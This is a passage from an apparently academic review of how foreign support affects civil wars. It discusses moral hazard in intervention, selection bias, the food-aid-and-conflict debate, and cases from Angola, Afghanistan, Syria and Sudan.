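Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, argues that the concept of moral hazard needs redefining before it fits humanitarian intervention, partly because the likelihood of genocidal violence varies. Insurance involves only an insurer and an insured, but a rebellion also involves a state that decides whether to retaliate. If the state would attack the group anyway, the group's leaders have less to lose by rebelling, so the prospect of intervention does less to encourage recklessness.

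Kuperman notes that a government facing possible intervention may limit its violence to avoid triggering it, or increase its violence to finish the rebellion before outsiders can act. The bargaining example shows when escalation is likely. Suppose the government has its usual 0.8 chance of winning if it attacks before help reaches the rebels, so that fighting is worth 0.72 to it. If it waits and help comes, the rebels will demand at least 0.42, which leaves the government no more than 0.58. If it waits and help does not come, it can keep up to 0.88. It does better to attack now if it thinks help is more than about 53 percent likely.

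The same threat can therefore embolden rebels and alarm the government, and either reaction could start the escalation. Arman Grigorian's chapter in the volume edited by Crawford and Kuperman is about third-party intervention and escalation in Kosovo. Under the threat of NATO air strikes in October 1998, Belgrade accepted a ceasefire there and withdrew forces. The KLA then reoccupied territory, and Belgrade resumed its offensive. When the bombing began in 1999, Belgrade turned to mass expulsion.

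Advocates of intervention say that a credible threat to intervene deters atrocities and that intervention stops them when deterrence fails. Critics say that intervention encourages rebellion by strengthening weak groups and making war easier for them. In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) compared these claims using a formal model. According to a summary by Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017), Kydd and Straus found that intervention can reduce the human toll of conflict if the outsider is strong and neutral enough.

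Neutrality matters because it affects what rebels can gain by provoking an intervention. Suppose the rebels could get a share of 0.2 in a peaceful deal, would lose 0.08 to the fighting in a war, and know that an outsider will stop any war by imposing a division. If the outsider imposes 0.2, the rebels end up with 0.12, so they have no reason to fight. If it imposes 0.5, they end up with 0.42, and they will fight unless the government offers at least that much. Strength matters because a strong outsider can stop the killing before many people have died. Intervention in Bosnia was slow and weak for three years, and in Kosovo it favoured the rebels' aims, so neither case shows what a strong, neutral intervention would have done.

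Auger and colleagues separate a direct effect, in which intervention reduces the harm done by a given amount of fighting, from a moral hazard effect, in which it leads to more fighting. If intervention cuts the deaths from a given amount of fighting by 40 percent, it still saves lives overall unless the amount of fighting rises by more than two thirds. Kuperman's two cases are evidence that a moral hazard effect exists, but they cannot show which effect is larger across all conflicts. He accepts that humanitarian intervention has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other violence.

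*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, a game-theoretic study of arming, negotiation and war, finds that interventions that make war less destructive for all sides make conflict more likely. If an outsider halved both sides' war costs in the bargaining example, a gap of 27 percentage points between the rebels' and the government's estimates of the likelihood of support would be enough to prevent a deal, down from 53.

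Outsiders could also punish atrocities without strengthening the rebels. In *Penalizing Atrocities*, Kydd (2022) modelled the Syrian war and compared penalizing the killing of civilians with creating a balance of power to push both sides to negotiate. In the model, a balance of power led the government to commit more atrocities and prolonged the war. A penalty for killing civilians barely changes the rebels' chance of winning, so it gives them less reason to demand more. Some moral hazard remains, because if the penalty lowered the rebels' expected losses from 0.08 to 0.05, they would refuse any share below 0.15 instead of 0.12.

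Kuperman suggests that the United States might have prevented the Kosovo war by warning the rebels that it would not support violent provocation and by joining European states in offering Belgrade incentives to restore Kosovo's autonomy. The warning would have lowered the rebels' expectations of support, but it could also have led Belgrade to believe that it could repress the province safely. Cunningham's results suggest that a government that feels safe tends to become more repressive. The incentives were meant to prevent that, so the warning would probably have been dangerous without them.

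### How the studies measure expectation

Expectations exist in people's minds, so most studies use a substitute that researchers can observe. Each substitute may also reflect something else.

| Study | Measure of expected support | What else it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Cetinyan | Ethnic groups' strength, including their access to foreign help | Traits that make a group both strong and easy to settle with |
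| Thyne | Hostile or friendly events between states | Foreign states reacting to unrest or already arming rebels |
| Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski | Predicted chance that a rival intervenes | Actual aid, and conditions that make wars long |
| Cunningham | Hierarchical ties to a stronger state | Peacetime aid, and the choice of stable partners |
| Kuperman | Leaders' own accounts of what they expected | Hindsight and self-justification |

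Thyne's measure can change every year, so it is better suited to explaining when a war begins. Hierarchical ties change slowly, so they are more useful for explaining why some countries rarely have civil wars than why a war broke out in a particular month. A predicted probability combines many conditions into one number, but it is unknown how accurately that number measures belief. Kuperman's interviews come closest to the beliefs themselves, but he conducted them years after the decisions, and the people he spoke to had reasons to present their choices as sensible or unavoidable.

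In the bargaining model, the danger of war depends largely on the gap between what the two sides expect, but the statistical measures give only one number for each country, group or war. If the government and the rebels both think support is 50 percent likely, the average estimate is 50. If the rebels say 90 and the government says 10, the average is still 50, but in the model only this second pair goes to war. A study that finds no effect of the average could therefore be missing a large effect of disagreement. A study that does find an effect may be picking up disagreement if the average and the gap tend to rise together, as they could when a neighbour makes threats that the rebels believe and the government ignores.

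Kuperman has detailed evidence about the rebels' expectations in both of his cases, but he infers the expectations of the Serb and Yugoslav leaders mainly from their public threats and actions. Records of the offers each side made before the fighting would help fill this gap. If a government raised its offer as foreign support became more likely and the rebels still refused, the two sides probably agreed that help might come but disagreed about how likely it was or how long a settlement would last. If the offer did not change, the government probably did not expect the support, or thought it could win before support arrived.

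## Separating cause from selection with natural experiments

Most evidence on foreign support compares wars that had it with wars that did not, but foreign states choose which wars to join, and this selection distorts the comparison. Some researchers have instead studied resources that reached a country at war for reasons unrelated to the war, such as food aid that increased after a good harvest in Kansas. These designs deal with selection better than ordinary comparisons, but the resources they study are seldom the troops and weapons that backers send to a warring side.

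### How selection creates a false effect

Suppose there are 100 civil wars and outside support has no effect on any of them. Half are stalemated and last 20 years on average, and the other half last 5. Foreign states support a side in 40 of the stalemated wars and 10 of the others. The wars with support last 17 years on average and those without it last 8, so support seems to double the length of a war.

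If researchers knew which wars were stalemated, they could compare like with like and the difference would vanish. Usually they have only a rough indicator, such as terrain. If 40 of the stalemated wars and 10 of the others are in the mountains, and backers don't care about terrain itself, then mountain wars last an average of 19.1 years with support and 12.5 without it. In the lowlands the averages are 12.5 and 5.9. Controlling for terrain therefore cuts the false effect only from 9 years to 6.6, almost three quarters of its original size.

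Adding control variables helps only if they capture what the backers knew. A foreign intelligence service may know that rebel commanders are quarrelling or that the army has not paid its officers, and no data set records this for the wars of the 1970s. Some controls add errors. Casualties and rebel strength partly result from foreign support, so holding them constant removes part of the effect under study.

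If backers join likely winners, as Gent argued they do when they help rebels, the bias runs the other way and support will seem to shorten wars. Sakstrup lists many things that draw states into civil wars, including ethnic, colonial and economic ties, natural resources, the strength of the rebels and the presence of other foreign states. Several of these could also affect how long a war lasts, and not all in the same direction, so nobody can say in advance what the direction of the overall bias is.

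Sambanis and colleagues describe the selection effects as "pernicious" and offer only indirect evidence on how intervention affects the start of civil wars. In their data, minor armed conflicts with foreign intervention were more likely to grow into civil wars. Intervention may have caused this, or foreign states may be good at spotting conflicts that are about to grow.

### Wheat harvests and food aid

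Between 1971 and 2006, the American government bought wheat from its farmers at a set price, stored the surplus and shipped much of it to poor countries as food aid. A large harvest therefore meant more food aid the following year, whatever was happening in the countries that received it. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) uses these harvest-driven changes in aid to estimate how the aid affected conflict in 125 countries.

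The study used instrumental variables, a method that requires an outside influence (the instrument) that changes the amount of food aid and affects conflict only through that aid. The instrument was the previous year's American harvest multiplied by the share of years in which a country received any American food aid. If food aid fuels conflict, conflict should rise after big harvests in countries that regularly received the aid, and rise less or not at all in countries that rarely did. The model also controlled for fixed differences between countries, anything that affected a whole region in a given year, and local weather.

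In a country that received American food aid every year, an extra million tonnes in the American wheat harvest brought about 3,600 more tonnes of wheat, and the chance of civil conflict was about 0.9 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.9 by 3.6 gives an effect of 0.25 percentage points for every 1,000 tonnes of aid, which cost about $275,000 in 2008. For the average country, 10 percent more food aid would raise the incidence of civil conflict by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 17.6 percent.

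The aid had little effect on whether conflicts started but made them last longer, most clearly for small conflicts with fewer than 1,000 deaths a year. Nunn and Qian (2012) had also reported an effect on the start of conflicts, but that result was not robust in the published article.

The estimate is surprisingly large. If it held everywhere, American wheat would account for 7 of the 17.6 points, or two fifths of the civil conflict in the sample, although the average shipment was worth only about $7.6 million a year. For a country that received 400,000 tonnes, a little over three standard deviations above the average, the estimate implies that the risk of conflict would rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The effect of an extra tonne must therefore be smaller for the largest recipients. Nunn and Qian defend the size of their estimate by comparing it with a study of World Bank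 aid in the Philippines, which found that conflict rose by 13.2 points while the aid was arriving.

A simple comparison of food aid and conflict shows no relationship. Nunn and Qian's estimate can be right only if something hid a large positive effect. They suggest that donors may cut aid to countries at war for political or logistical reasons. Errors in the aid figures could also weaken the correlation. But American policy was to send food to countries in conflict or at risk of it, which should have made the correlation too high.

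### Wheat and audio cassettes

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue that the 36 years in the design are not 36 separate experiments. American wheat production and conflict in poor countries both rose slowly and then fell over the period, and the instrument's correlation with its own value a year earlier is above 0.9. The 36 years may therefore amount to one or two eras, over which two unrelated series can easily rise and fall together.

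They demonstrated this with worldwide sales of audio cassettes, which followed the same rise and fall. In a simplified version of the model, cassette sales worked as an instrument for food aid at least as well as wheat. The estimated effect of aid was 0.85 points per 1,000 tonnes with cassettes and 0.51 with wheat, and only the cassette estimate was statistically significant. They also generated 1,000 artificial instruments that drifted at random from year to year and had no connection to food aid, and the resulting estimates of aid's effect on conflict were mostly positive. Aid and conflict rose and fell together, so an artificial series that happened to track one usually tracked the other in the same direction. The estimate divides the series' relationship with conflict by its relationship with aid, so it was usually positive.

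These two tests leave out the comparison between regular and irregular recipients, which is the main strength of the original design. Christian and Barrett argue that the comparison does not help if regular recipients are more exposed to worldwide swings in conflict. For example, the share of regular recipients in conflict might rise from 15 to 25 percent during the 1980s and then fall back, for reasons unrelated to food, while the share of irregular recipients stays at 15 percent. If American harvests were also large in those years, the design would attribute the extra conflict to food aid.

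Superpower rivalry is a plausible cause of such a swing. Countries that regularly received American food also tended to receive more American military aid. Nunn and Qian partly account for this by letting the effect of a country's average American military aid vary by year, but they do not control for Soviet arms or secret help to rebels. Their estimate of food aid's effect could therefore partly reflect foreign military support.

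In their own tests, Nunn and Qian allowed for conflict in the previous year, and the immediate effect of 1,000 tonnes of wheat aid fell to 0.16 percentage points. Because one year of conflict makes another more likely, the total effect over time was 0.37 points. They also replaced wheat with ten crops that the United States never shipped as food aid, such as oranges and lettuce, and none had a significant positive link to conflict.

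The crop test is less reassuring than it looks. On a scale that makes crops comparable, the coefficient is 0.45 for wheat and −0.43 for watermelons. The watermelon estimate is less precise and not statistically significant at the usual level, but American watermelons cannot have made any country more peaceful. A coefficient that large for an irrelevant crop suggests that slow trends produce large coefficients by chance, as Christian and Barrett argue.

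*Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, a 2017 version of Christian and Barrett's work, said that their simulations invalidated the claim that aid causes conflict. The 2022 version more carefully says that the cassette result does not mean food aid has no effect, and it discusses remedies such as relating year-to-year changes instead of levels. The *Economic Journal* published the work in 2024. The fair reading of the exchange is that the effect of food aid on conflict is unknown, because the design cannot distinguish it from a coincidence of trends.

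USAID, the American agency that ran much of the food aid, objected on different grounds. It issued a technical brief that questioned the use of whole countries and years as the unit of analysis. Food may go to one province while the fighting is in another, and national data cannot show whether they were in the same place. *Crunching the Numbers on Climate Change, Conflict, and Food Aid* (Meyerhoff, 2014) reports that researchers at the University of Maryland also repeated the analysis with several changes, including leaving out 1971 to 1974, when the wheat data are patchy, and that the brief used their work to dispute the finding. The agency had an interest in the answer, but its objection about units is sound. The economist Sébastien Mary, whose 2019 article also disputes the finding, told the University of Kansas that he had seen no clear explanation of why the harm from food aid should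 outweigh the good (*Adverse effects of humanitarian food aid disputed in new study*, 2019).

### Military aid and Colombian army bases

In *Bases, Bullets and Ballots*, Dube and Naidu (2014) studied US military aid to Colombia, whose government was fighting left-wing guerrillas. This aid was much closer to support for a warring side. Part of it went to particular army bases, so Dube and Naidu compared municipalities with and without a base as the aid rose and fell.

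Washington may have sent more aid because the war in Colombia was getting worse, so "Bases, Bullets, and Ballots" uses American military aid to countries outside Latin America as an instrument for aid to Colombia. When that total rises for reasons unrelated to Colombia, aid to Colombia tends to rise with it, and the extra money reaches the municipalities with bases.

Increases in aid raised paramilitary attacks more in municipalities with bases than in those without, but had no effect on guerrilla attacks. Paramilitaries were armed groups outside the official forces, and Dube and Naidu describe them as colluding with the army in an earlier version of the paper. Paramilitary killings also rose in election years, especially where elections were close, and voter turnout fell more in municipalities with bases.

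In the formal models, help for a government strengthens it, but in Colombia some of the benefit seems to have reached the paramilitaries, a third armed group with aims of its own. Such a group can make a war harder to settle, because the government can't promise that the group will respect a deal with the guerrillas.

The design's main limit is that it measures only differences between municipalities. If American aid had helped the army cut guerrilla attacks by a tenth across the whole country, both kinds of municipality would have improved equally and the estimate would be zero. The result for guerrilla attacks therefore doesn't show that the aid failed to weaken the guerrillas nationally. Attacks may also have moved from one municipality to another, which would exaggerate the difference. The design also can't estimate the aid's effect on the length or outcome of the war, because there was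 only one war.

Christian and Barrett's objection also applies here. Worldwide American military aid is a single yearly series, and if it rose in the years when paramilitaries were expanding around army bases for other reasons, Dube and Naidu would mistake that expansion for an effect of the aid. They make a narrower claim than Nunn and Qian, since their comparison is within one country and the aid went to known places.

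### The end of the Cold War

The largest change in foreign support since 1945 came around 1990, when the Soviet Union stopped funding its clients' wars and then collapsed, and the United States lost its main reason to arm the other side. The change resulted mostly from events in Moscow and Washington, not in Angola or Cambodia, and it affected many wars at almost the same time. If rival support prolongs wars, many of these wars should have ended soon afterwards.

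Fearon counts 48 civil wars in progress worldwide in 1992, when nearly one in three countries had one (leaving out the very smallest states), and between the high twenties and low thirties in most years after 2000. Anderson attributes this decline partly to the fall in outside support for both sides of the same war.

The figures on endings are less dramatic. Fearon's list has 51 wars that ended between 1991 and 2014, about 2.1 a year. His average of 1.77 endings a year for the whole period since 1945 implies about 1.6 a year before 1991. The rate rose by about a third, but far more wars were under way in the early 1990s than in the first decades of the Cold War, so the number of endings would have risen even if each war's chance of ending had stayed the same.

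Other things changed at the same time. With the Cold War vetoes gone, the number of UN peacekeeping operations rose from fewer than four a year before 1989 to about seventeen after 1993. Most of the earlier missions dealt with wars between states, while almost all the later ones dealt with civil wars. Of the 51 wars that ended after 1991, 21 had a UN mission, and Fearon thinks it plausible that peacekeeping and related help account for a meaningful part of the decline. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of peacekeeping from that of the loss of arms shipments. The Soviet collapse also started new wars, which is why the number of ongoing civil wars peaked just as the superpowers were leaving.

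A stronger test would compare wars that had superpower support with wars that did not. Suppose the annual chance of ending rose from 5 to 15 percent after 1990 in the first group and from 10 to 14 percent in the second. The second group's 4-point increase estimates the effect of changes common to all wars, so the loss of superpower support would account for the other 6 points of the first group's increase. This works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and the UN may well have sent missions mainly to wars that the superpowers had just agreed to stop supporting.

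The timing of the aid cutoffs was also not entirely independent of the wars. Washington and Moscow cut off some clients sooner than others, and may have first dropped those that were about to lose or sign a deal anyway. A researcher would therefore have to use the date of the general withdrawal instead of the date each client lost its aid, which makes the estimate less precise.

### How close aid comes to military support

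Food aid resembles military support when fighters get hold of it. Nunn and Qian cite reports that between 20 and 80 percent of shipments to Somalia in the early 1990s were looted, stolen or confiscated, and that the thieves traded food for arms in Ethiopia. During the Biafran war in Nigeria in the late 1960s, the rebel leader Odumegwu Ojukwu made aid agencies use his planes, charged them for it and filled the spare space with weapons. In Rwanda in the early 1990s, the government stole aid so often that donors cancelled shipments several times.

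Both sides can take food aid, so it works most like a small amount of support to both, which fits Nunn and Qian's finding that it prolongs minor conflicts. It is a poor guide to the effect of an armoured brigade or an air campaign, which can decide a war.

Food aid also involves much smaller sums than military intervention. The average country in Nunn and Qian's sample received about $7.6 million worth of American wheat a year. Sakstrup cites estimates that Zimbabwe was spending $27 million a month on its part in the Congo war in 1999, and that the Russian air campaign in Syria cost $2.3 to $4 million a day at first. A year of average food aid would have paid for two or three days of the Russian campaign.

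Some aid may affect conflict without supplying either side. In the Philippine study, villages received a few payments of $6,000 over seven years, which cannot have paid for much fighting. A project of that size might give rebels something to attack or give the army a reason to move in. Christian and Barrett mention a 2017 review of research on development aid and violence that found 9,413 relevant studies, of which 19 had a plausible way to identify causes and only 5 covered several countries over time. Even this large field offers little that researchers studying military support could use.

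A natural experiment on military support itself would need changes in support that come from the backer's own affairs. Sakstrup and Tolstrup found that between 1975 and 2009 democracies were less likely than autocracies to get involved in civil wars abroad, and attributed this to competitive elections, checks on the executive and critical media. An election that brings a sceptic to power, or a budget crisis, could cut a client's support for reasons that have little to do with the battlefield. Clean cases are hard to find, though. Zimbabwe's economy could no longer sustain the Congo war by late 2000, but the cost of the war was part of the reason. Elections pose a different problem because governments and rebels can anticipate them and may fight harder or stall in talks beforehand, so some of the effect would come before the support changes.

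## Case evidence on what ends foreign-backed wars

Clean natural experiments on military support are rare, so researchers also study why individual wars ended. A history of one war can include facts that no data set contains, such as a foreign government's reasons for cutting off arms. But authors usually pick their own cases, and tend to pick those that suit their theory. Fearon and Laitin avoided this by choosing wars at random.

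### A random draw of thirty wars

Fearon and Laitin worked from a list of civil wars since 1955 from the Political Instability Task Force, a research project funded by the US government. They wrote a short history of how each war ended and coded the outcomes of the 119 that had finished. They based each outcome on who ended up in control of the state or region, whether or not anyone had signed a peace agreement. By that standard, Guatemala's government won its war. The UN sponsored the peace settlement, but the army had almost crushed the guerrillas, who gained very little from the settlement.

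Outright victories usually came early. Among wars over central government, the median length was three years if the government won outright, four if the rebels took power, nine if the two sides agreed to share power, and thirteen if the government had the upper hand but bought off the remaining rebels with minor concessions.

Fearon and Laitin picked 30 wars at random to find out what had ended each one. Eight were still going on in 2008. The other 22 had ended, or 23 if the Kurdish and Shia risings in Iraq are counted separately. In 15 of the 23, experts on the war thought a change in foreign support had helped to end it.

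| Change in support | Wars | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Government lost support | Ethiopia (Eritrea), Laos, North Yemen, Rwanda (1990–98) | Three rebel victories, one power-sharing deal |
| Rebels gained support | Azerbaijan (Nagorno-Karabakh), Iraq (Kurds, 1990s), Burundi | Two cases of de facto autonomy, one power-sharing deal |
| Rebels lost support | Jordan, Iraq (Shia), Mozambique, Ethiopia (Oromo) | Four government victories, two of them with minor concessions |
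| Government gained support | Hungary, Rwanda (1963–66) | Two government victories |
| Government gained, rebels lost | Morocco (Western Sahara) | Government victory |
| Both sides lost support | Chad | Government victory with minor concessions |

In 14 of these wars the change favoured one side, which won 12 of them and got a share of power in the other two. This is roughly what Fearon and Laitin's formal model predicts.

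Mozambique is one of the clearer examples of a war ending after a foreign backer withdrew. Rhodesia's white government created the RENAMO rebels, and South Africa took over as their sponsor after 1979. RENAMO was gaining civilian support when apartheid began to collapse and South African help stopped. Its leaders recognised their weakness and asked the United Nations to monitor a settlement. In Ethiopia, the government lost its backer when Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet aid in 1989. The Ethiopian ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, turned to Israel, which promised military help if he let Ethiopian Jews emigrate. Rebels still took the capital in 1991, and the new government let Eritrea vote on independence.

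North Yemen fits the model less well. Egypt had sent up to 60,000 troops to protect the republican government against royalist tribes backed by Saudi Arabia and Britain. It withdrew them after losing the Six Day War to Israel in 1967, and the president they had protected fell at once. Saudi Arabia also lost interest, and the republicans and royalists came to terms over the next three years. The model predicts a victory when one side loses its backer, but here both sides lost theirs and compromised, which is closer to Anderson's view that rival backers prevent a deal.

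After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Shia rebels rose in the south and Kurdish rebels in the north. Both faced the same government and had the same potential backer, which allows a comparison rarely possible in statistical studies. The United States had encouraged the Shia rising but did not help it, and Saddam Hussein's forces put it down within weeks. In the north, Washington feared that a wave of Kurdish refugees would unsettle Turkey, so it restricted Iraqi air power there, and by 1998 the Kurds had de facto autonomy. The comparison is imperfect because Kurdish groups had been fighting on and off since 1961 and the Shia rising had less popular support than its leaders expected.

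### How much the random cases prove

To check whether backers were only reacting to the battlefield, Fearon and Laitin asked why support had changed or stayed the same in the 15 finished wars and the eight ongoing ones. The backer's reasons lay mainly outside the war in 14 of these 23 cases, lay in the war itself in six, and were mixed in three. Among the finished wars, the split is nine, three and three. A later summary in the same draft gives 16 instead of 14, so the exact figures are not reliable, but outside reasons are the most common in both versions.

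Other counts are also uncertain. Fearon and Laitin originally coded 12 of 22 finished wars as ending after a change in support, before they split the Iraqi case and reconsidered others. A research assistant who read the same histories counted 11, and the two codings agreed on every war except Cuba, Jordan and Rwanda. The assistant also read the histories of all the finished wars and found that foreign support significantly influenced the ending in 35 percent of them. That estimate is safer than the 65 percent from the random sample, which seems by chance to contain many such wars.

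More importantly, nobody counted how often support changes in years when a war does not end. If backers arrived or left about once every five years, about eight of 23 wars would show such a change in their last two years, even if support had no effect on endings. If backers came and went every two and a half years, about 15 would, which is the number Fearon and Laitin found.

Fearon and Laitin report no case in which a significant change in foreign support failed to end a war, but their own case histories contain some. The United States and Thailand stopped supporting the hill rebels in Burma in the 1990s. Most of the groups made deals with the government, but the war remained listed as ongoing. American intervention drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001, and that war continued too. Fearon and Laitin accept that their sources could have missed changes that had no effect, since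 people who write about the end of a war look for what ended it.

Seven of the finished wars ended without any important change in foreign support. Rebels won in Cuba, Uganda and East Timor (1999), governments won in the Ogaden, Punjab and East Timor (1991), and the war on Bougainville ended in a deal. A change of leader on one side helped explain nine of the 22 endings. But in a preliminary statistical test, a new head of government made little difference unless the rebels had put him in power.

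### Angola and Congo-Brazzaville

Angola's war began in 1975, as Portugal gave up its colony. Cuban troops and Soviet weapons kept the MPLA in control of the capital, while South Africa and the United States helped its rivals, including UNITA. In 1976 the US Congress barred covert aid and South Africa pulled its troops back, but the war went on because South Africa kept supplying UNITA from Namibia. The United States resumed its aid in 1986. By 1988 Cuba had about 50,000 soldiers in Angola.

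The Tripartite Accord of 1988 dealt with the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the independence of Namibia. UNITA was not a party to it, and the fighting in Angola went on for more than two years. Han and Keskin give the accord too much credit when they write that the confrontation between Cuba and South Africa shaped the war's eventual resolution through it. The Angolan government and UNITA signed a peace agreement in May 1991, and Washington and Moscow agreed to stop arming them. The war resumed after the 1992 election and lasted another ten years.

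*Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, Anderson's thesis, covers the years up to 1991, and its argument fits the Angolan war well in that period. Rival backers probably kept the war going in the 1980s. The argument fits the years after 1992 badly, because the war continued without the superpower rivalry. By then the government could pay for its army with oil, and UNITA could pay for its own with diamonds.

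Angola's war also spread to neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville. In June 1997 fighting broke out in Brazzaville between the forces of President Lissouba and the militia of Denis Sassou-Nguesso, a former president. The Angolan government accused Lissouba of helping UNITA, and in October it sent troops and aircraft to help Sassou-Nguesso. Brazzaville fell in mid-October.

A single variable for two-sided support would group this war with Angola's civil war, but nobody was willing to fight the Angolan army on Lissouba's behalf. Han and Keskin list France among his supporters, but several accounts of the war put France, or the French oil company Elf, on the other side. If those accounts are right, Lissouba had little foreign help, so the foreign support was barely two-sided.

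Angola's intervention in Congo-Brazzaville supports Lacina's criticism of Anderson. Angola ran little risk of a clash with another army, so it could send enough forces to win, while Cuba and South Africa risked fighting each other when they intervened in Angola. But the quick victory did not bring lasting peace. Militias loyal to Lissouba and his allies went back to war in late 1998, and Angolan troops, who were still there, helped Sassou-Nguesso fight them.

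### Afghanistan in 1992 and 2021

President Najibullah's government survived for three years after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, though many observers had expected it to collapse quickly. It held the city of Jalalabad against a rebel offensive that spring. Moscow was still sending weapons, fuel, food, and the money Najibullah used to pay local militias. In September 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop arming both sides from the start of 1992, and in December the Soviet Union dissolved. Within months Abdul Rashid Dostum, the most powerful militia commander, changed sides, and the rebels entered Kabul in April 1992.

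The sequence in Afghanistan suggests that Soviet supplies mattered more than Soviet soldiers to the government's survival. It fits Fearon and Laitin's view that the loss of a backer ends wars, and Soviet aid ended mostly because of developments in Moscow. It fits poorly with Chang and Sellak's model, in which equal aid to both sides cancels out, so ending it for both should leave their chances unchanged. The Afghan government depended on its patron far more than the rebels depended on theirs, because the rebels could tax villages, capture weapons and turn to Pakistan.

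The rebel victory did not end the fighting either. The factions that had beaten Najibullah fought one another for Kabul, and Fearon and Laitin list the war that began in 1992 as ongoing in 2008. Their model has one rebel group, which either wins or loses, but a coalition that wins because the government collapses may still have to settle who will rule.

In the same draft, Fearon and Laitin wrote that NATO support was strong enough to keep the government in Kabul in power but not to defeat the Taliban. They did not try to predict what would happen if NATO left. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban that set a date for withdrawal, and the Afghan government took no part in it. President Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August, two weeks before the last American soldiers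 left.

The United States was still funding the Afghan army when it collapsed in 2021. Many commanders and governors expected to lose and surrendered or made terms with the Taliban. Foreign contractors who had kept the army's aircraft flying were also leaving, so both the expected and the actual loss of support contributed to the collapse. Najibullah's soldiers in 1989 had better reason to think that help would continue. A model that gives each side a fixed chance of victory in each period cannot represent this kind of collapse, in which each surrender gives the next commander a reason to surrender too.

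The 2021 US withdrawal from Afghanistan is weaker evidence than the Soviet one of what happens when a backer leaves for reasons unrelated to the war, because the United States left partly because twenty years of fighting had convinced its leaders that they could not win. The US withdrawal also only partly supports Linebarger and Enterline's finding about divided government. Biden's party controlled both houses of Congress when he withdrew, as their argument would predict, but Trump had signed the agreement to leave while the opposition held the House of Representatives.

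### Syria, where the backers never announced that they were leaving

The Syrian government fell in December 2024, although Russia and Iran had not publicly abandoned it. Russia's air force had rescued President Assad when he was losing ground in 2015, and by 2020 the front lines had mostly stopped moving. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled part of the north-west, attacked towards Aleppo. They took the city within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

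Assad's backers were in no position to rescue him again. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2022. Hezbollah had just come out of a war with Israel that killed its leader and many of its commanders. Iran began to pull its people out. The wars that weakened his backers were outside Syria, so the case fits Fearon and Laitin's model of shocks from outside.

A change in how much foreign backers can send is harder to record in a data set than their arrival or departure. A researcher who listed the states on each side would find the same names in October 2024 as in October 2023, though the amount they could send had changed. Fearon and Laitin recommend studying when backers arrive and leave, but even that could miss the change that mattered most.

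Han and Keskin's count of opposing pairs of intervening states fits the length of Syria's war better than its ending. They name Russia and Iran on one side and the United States, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Qatar on the other, which makes eight pairs. If each pair lowers the chance of an ending by about 10 percent, a war that would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of ending each year has a chance of about 9 percent and lasts nearly twelve years on average. Syria's war lasted more than thirteen. But the count gave no reason to expect that the war would be decided in twelve days.

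The weakness of Assad's own army also mattered. Its soldiers were so badly paid that he raised the pay of career soldiers by half during the rebel offensive. The army might have held out with either better troops or the kind of Russian air support that had saved it in 2015. Some fighting continued after Assad fell, and in 2025 the new government's forces clashed with Alawite gunmen on the coast and with Druze militias in the south.

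### Reading causes from a single war

A regression on yearly data would treat Afghanistan in 1992 and in 2021 much the same way, because in both years support for the government stopped and the rebels won. Case histories show that the order of events differed. In 1992 the militias defected after supplies stopped, while in 2021 much of the army gave up before support had fully ended. Only the 2021 sequence suggests that anticipation of the withdrawal contributed much to the government's defeat. Case histories also help to show whether a backer left because of the war or because of something at home, which researchers using regressions have to assume or find an instrument for.

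Historians sometimes disagree about why a foreign backer withdrew. Syria sent troops into Jordan in 1970 to help the Palestinian fighters there and then withdrew them. One account attributes the withdrawal to fear that Israel would intervene, which would make it a result of the war. Others attribute it to a power struggle in Damascus. Fearon and Laitin coded the case as mixed.

Writers call foreign support balanced in hindsight, when neither side has won, so the label partly describes the stalemate it is supposed to explain. Fearon and Laitin admit this about their own account of the wars in Darfur and Congo, so they trust their findings on changes in support more than their findings on steady support.

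A single case also cannot show how large an effect is. Najibullah's fall shows that losing Soviet aid can bring down a government, but not by how many months that loss shortened his time in power, because nobody can observe an Afghanistan in which the aid continued. Apart from the random sample, the wars in this section are famous ones that ended dramatically or lasted unusually long. Wars in which a backer left and little changed, as in Burma, get less attention.

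### Sudan since 2023

Nobody yet knows how Sudan's war will end, so accounts of its foreign support cannot be shaped by hindsight. The war began in April 2023, when the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, fell out after ruling the country together. The RSF grew out of the militias that fought in Darfur in the 2000s, and that war is one of the thirty in the random sample. AsiaOne's *United Arab Emirates quits US-led Sudan peace group, citing lack of consensus* (2026) puts the death toll at nearly 60,000 but notes that it could be much higher, while Reuters' *UAE pulls out of Sudan peace group* refers to an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

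The best-documented foreign support is for the RSF, and most of the evidence points to the United Arab Emirates. According to The Independent's *Outside powers' reported backing for Sudan's warring sides helps fuel fighting*, an unnamed US official said American intelligence agencies had found that the UAE was sending the RSF drones, machine guns and artillery, and that it sent more in the autumn of 2025. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company linked to the ruling family had hired Colombian fighters for the RSF since 2024. Some of these fighters were in El Fasher when the RSF captured the city in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians.

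In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported grounds to believe that a network of people and companies in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF (Reuters, *Foreign drones fuelling Sudan war crimes, says UN*, 2026). The mission also said that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped run drones and other advanced weapons. In November, Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds* reported that a separate panel of UN experts had established "conclusively", in a confidential report, that the Abu Dhabi company hired the fighters.

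The UAE denies giving either side arms or any other military support and says it has investigated the company. Chad calls the allegations false. Somalia says it did not permit military use of its territory but admits "gaps" in sharing information with its regions.

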